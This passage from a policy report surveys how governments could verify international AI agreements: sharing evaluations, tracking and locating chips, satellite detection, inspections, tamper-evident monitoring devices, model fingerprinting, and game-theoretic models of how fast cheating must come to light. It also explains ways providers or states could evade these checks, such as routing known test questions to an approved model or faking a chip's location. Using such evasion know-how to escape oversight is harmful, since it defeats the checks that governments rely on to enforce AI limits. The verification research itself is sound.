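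Partners can also check a sample of the marked answers. If one institute had misjudged 10 percent of a model's answers, a second institute that re-marked 30 randomly chosen answers would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰). This takes little work, but it works only if the answers are genuine and the first institute is allowed to share them. Sharing is hardest when the answers concern biological weapons.

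Acceptance will still depend on governments' trust in the institute, which they can withdraw. Most countries relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX until the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019. China grounded it two days before the United States did, and European regulators did their own review before allowing it to fly again. An AI institute that approved a model shortly before a serious accident could lose its partners' trust just as quickly.

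Rival governments have less trust in each other's evaluations to begin with. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The findings may be correct, but the Chinese government has little reason to accept a competitor's evaluation, and the US government would treat a Chinese test of an American model the same way. China is also outside the Network, so its testers have not worked with the members' testers to find out why their scores differ.

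American and Chinese testers could begin as the pilot did, with an arithmetic test of an open-weight model. They would not need the developer's permission, and the test would reveal nothing about weapons. If both sides tested the same model and exchanged their code and the model's answers, each would learn how the other works. They would also find out whether the two rival governments can agree on a test result before they try to agree on how to respond to one.

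## Whether commitments can be checked

Even if American and Chinese testers agreed on a model's score, neither government would know whether the other was keeping its promises about that model. How hard this is to check depends mostly on what was promised.

An exchange of test methods needs almost no checking, because the recipient can run the software and see whether it works. A promise to send alerts is harder to check, because a government breaks it by not sending one, which others may not notice. If a government promises to test models before release, others need proof that the released model is the same one that was tested. A limit on training is the hardest to check, because inspectors have to find out what large numbers of chips have been used for, including undeclared chips.

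Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated how well governments could check several kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | If it started today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
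| Rules for AI in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last row suggests that the understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be hard to verify. To confirm that a human took part in a decision to attack, an outsider would need to know what happened inside another country's command system.

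*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways a government could break a limit on training. It could misdescribe what its chips did, or describe it truthfully and hope that nobody noticed the violation. It could also run a secret job in a known data centre, or use a data centre that nobody else knew about. A cheater will choose the method least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch each of the first three 90 percent of the time but the last only 30 percent, a careful cheater has about a 30 percent chance of being caught.

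### Declarations and insiders

Checking would start with companies declaring to the verifier, in confidence, which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. This is cheap and could begin at once, but companies can lie or leave things out. Declarations are still useful because inspectors can compare them with other evidence, and because an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its use.

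The verifier wants information quickly, while a company may want to keep sensitive details private until they matter less. Cryptography allows a compromise. The company first hands over a short string of characters that is computed from its records but reveals nothing about them. When the company later discloses the records, the verifier recomputes the string to check whether anyone has altered them.

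Many people would know if a declaration about a large AI project were false. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a serious violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. If AI did most of the work and only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because a government that planned to cheat would choose loyal people and watch them.

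Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests adding asylum for informants and their families. Nobody knows how well this would work in a country that severely punishes people who inform on the state.

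Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. Scher favors sponsoring research into better lie detection for such interviews, since even a weak sign of lying could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology.

### Finding hidden data centres

Intelligence agencies can look for secret clusters without the other government's permission, using informants, intercepted messages and financial records. They have done similar work on weapons programmes for decades. But their findings are hard for third countries to verify, and publishing the evidence may expose its source.

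Satellites are good at finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a data centre with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. It draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The detectability estimate relies heavily on one open-source image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, though intelligence agencies may do better.

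Electricity records have similar limits. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but that load could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. A foreign government would also need the power company's cooperation to see the records.

How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit governments set for training runs. MIRI's draft treaty caps each run at 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals, including one by Aguirre, allow 10²⁷. The times below assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate used earlier for the treaty.

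| Hidden H100 chips | Would satellites find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Probably, though concealment might work | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | Probably, without concealment | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Almost certainly not | 9.5 months | 790 years |

Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a high ceiling than a low one. A cluster that satellites would probably miss could exceed the ceiling in MIRI's proposed treaty within a month.

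Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could build underground or underwater. But such a project would need specialist contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

### Following the chips

Inspectors could instead track AI chips from the factory, because production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record every new chip as it left the factory, and each chip would then be subject to random checks until its owner destroyed it.

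Older chips are harder to follow. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. In a separate search of large sites only, Epoch AI identified facilities holding 15 percent of the chips.

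A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026) think governments could introduce this check in about a year at fairly low cost. The check reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

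Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to account for the work the chips do. The data centre lists its jobs and the chip-hours each one used. Power meters show how hard the chips were working. The inspectors then rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared jobs on a secure cluster and compare the results. If the declared jobs are genuine and use nearly all the available chip-hours, few are left for a secret job.

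A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the measurements are accurate to within 5 percent, 360,000 chip-hours could go undetected, enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. In two months, a cheater could exceed MIRI's ceiling while staying within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues accept that this method suits only agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. It also requires possibly millions of sensors, which nobody has yet built for this purpose, and a way to detect jobs that a cheater has designed to look genuine.

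### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the records and put up cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. But it takes a lot of staff time, and a visit by itself shows only what is there that day.

Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already on their way to China. During the inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who shows them around and make sure the equipment runs.

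Video tours cost less than in-person visits, but a cheater could stage them or generate the footage with AI. Even the United States has trouble paying for enough visits. The Trump administration requested $450 million in 2027 funding for the bureau that enforces US export controls, and Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the bureau's resource gap. An international inspection agency would face the same costs and would also have to persuade governments to let it in.

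Secret and military sites are the hardest to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. Still, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in 1988, and the two governments later accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties on nuclear weapons. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites START as a precedent but doubts that today's leaders would accept anything similar for AI.

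If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner can switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. This is reliable, but the owner loses everything the chips would have earned, including from harmless work.

### Devices that report on chips

A device could avoid this loss by confirming that a chip had followed the rules without revealing the model it was running. One way is to use security features inside the chip, which starts only with approved software. That software records its work and signs a certificate stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. A related feature, confidential computing, lets an agreed program examine encrypted material and release only a result such as "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a trial with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit.

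This would be the most precise method if the chips were secure, but they often are not. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these and related features. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

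Alternatively, engineers could add separate devices to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing them where a data centre connects to the outside world. Each device would turn the passing traffic into short, dated strings like those used for declarations. If the verifier later had questions, the company would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic.

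Other devices could sit closer to the chips and issue receipts for their work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how an owner could add up these receipts to prove a negative, such as that a set of chips did no AI work in a given month. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the casing can be breakable as long as tampering leaves visible traces, because a cheater would have to open many devices and inspectors would probably notice.

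Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues think several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and install some of them. Scher and Thiergart expected one version to take up to two years just to design and test. Baker and colleagues add that the most thorough devices would require new hardware next to the AI chips.

The two sides could reassure each other that the devices were not also spying tools by agreeing on one simple, public design and taking random samples apart. Hidden clusters would still be a problem, because a device can only monitor a chip it is attached to.

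### Matching the tested model to the one on sale

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then sell a different one, or change the model after the test. To prevent this, the developer can run the model in a sealed part of the processor that produces a signed fingerprint of the model and its settings. The testing institute records the fingerprint during the test, and anyone can later check whether an answer came from the same model.

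Google and Amazon already rent out hardware with such sealed areas, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), but do not offer the feature in their main services for AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document anything similar. The same study estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is less confident because AI services still lack a system for managing the secret keys. It also warns that a provider that controls every part of the process could fake the result.

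An institute could regularly ask a model the same questions and watch for changes in its answers, without the provider's help. This is cheap, but a dishonest provider might recognise the questions and send them to the approved model.

### Noticing a missing alert

Most studies of verification concern computing rather than accidents, and counting chips does little to reveal an unreported incident. Checking whether incidents are reported depends more on people and records. Whistleblowers can report a cover-up, and a law can require companies to keep dated logs of what their AI agents do.

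The receiving government can also estimate how often the other side fails to report an intrusion. Suppose that in one year China's network defenders discover 20 intrusions by American AI agents on their own, and that American alerts covered 15 of them, or 75 percent. If the Americans sent 60 alerts in all, and those also covered 75 percent of all intrusions, the total would be about 80. The true number is probably higher, because defenders are likely to find the more conspicuous intrusions, which Americans are also more likely to notice and report.

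A missing alert does not necessarily mean that a company broke its promise, because it may not have noticed the incident yet, as happened at first with the Medicare breach. Dated logs would help show whether the company was unaware of the incident or concealed it, because they would show when it first knew.

### How quickly cheating has to come to light

The repeated game used earlier to compare a halt with mutual alerts can show how much a slow check matters. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheater receives the temptation payoff T in each of them and the punishment payoff P from then on. With a weight of w on the next round, this is worth

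T(1 − wᵏ)/(1 − w) + wᵏP/(1 − w).

Keeping the agreement is still worth R/(1 − w), where R is the reward for mutual compliance. It is at least as good as cheating when

wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is still 7/9 for the halt and 1/3 for alerts. But because w is less than 1, wᵏ shrinks as k grows, so governments must care more about the future to make up for a slower check.

| Rounds before discovery | Weight needed for a halt | Weight needed for alerts |
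|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

If both governments have a weight of 0.9, the halt survives only if cheating is detected within two rounds, whereas the alert agreement survives even if detection takes ten. The alert agreement can therefore rely on slow methods, such as whistleblowers and yearly comparisons of records, but a halt needs checks that detect forbidden training while it is under way.

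The halt looks even worse if secret research could produce a decisive lead. Suppose each hidden round gives the cheater a 10 percent chance of a lead worth 10 in every later round. After three hidden rounds, the chance is 27 percent and the cheater's average later payoff is about 3.4. Mutual restraint yields 3, so no weight below 1 on later payoffs can sustain the halt. After two hidden rounds, the average is 2.7, which is less than 3, so the halt could still hold between very patient governments.

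A check can help even if it often fails. If it has a probability p of catching a cheater in each round, the weight needed is

(T − R)/(T − R + p(R − P)).

With p at one in three, the halt requires a weight of 0.91. A second, independent check of the same quality lowers this to 0.86. This is a good reason to combine methods, as Baker and colleagues recommend, but the methods have to be independent. They may not be, because a security service that intimidates whistleblowers can also arrange what inspectors see.

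### The dispute over readiness

Harack and colleagues think that governments could check compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They reached this view while assuming that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical devices until engineers have done much more work on them.

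Both studies date from July 2025. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that monitoring devices still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they could withstand attacks by a state. The earlier forecast of "a few years" could still be right, since it depended on political will, but it gives little idea of when the work will be finished until governments start paying for it.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, fears that governments could completely lose the ability to restrain AI. He cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in about 20 months at the faster one. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could then train that model in 29 days, compared with 79 years today.

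He also points out that a model may need 10,000 chips or more for training but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. An agreement reached after a dangerous model exists would therefore be much harder to check than one that prevents its training.

Governments could slow this process by restricting research on algorithms, but that would be harder to check than a limit on training. According to Scher, about half the new techniques in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Verifiers would have to watch researchers instead, perhaps tens of thousands of them, and this would become less effective as AI took over the researchers'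 work.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different limits in mind. The optimists make a good case for checking the largest training runs in known data centres, while the pessimists are probably right that no government could enforce a low limit for decades. Baker and colleagues themselves doubt that verification can hold back a given ability forever. They see it as a way to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

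Access may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the United States could test some of these methods while enforcing its chip controls, and later use them for international agreements. This would provide practical experience soon, but China calls those controls coercion and would have little reason to trust tools the United States developed to enforce them. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI chips on the same sites as advanced military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could later visit without seeing weapons. A government can do this without negotiating with anyone, but it has to decide before it builds the sites.
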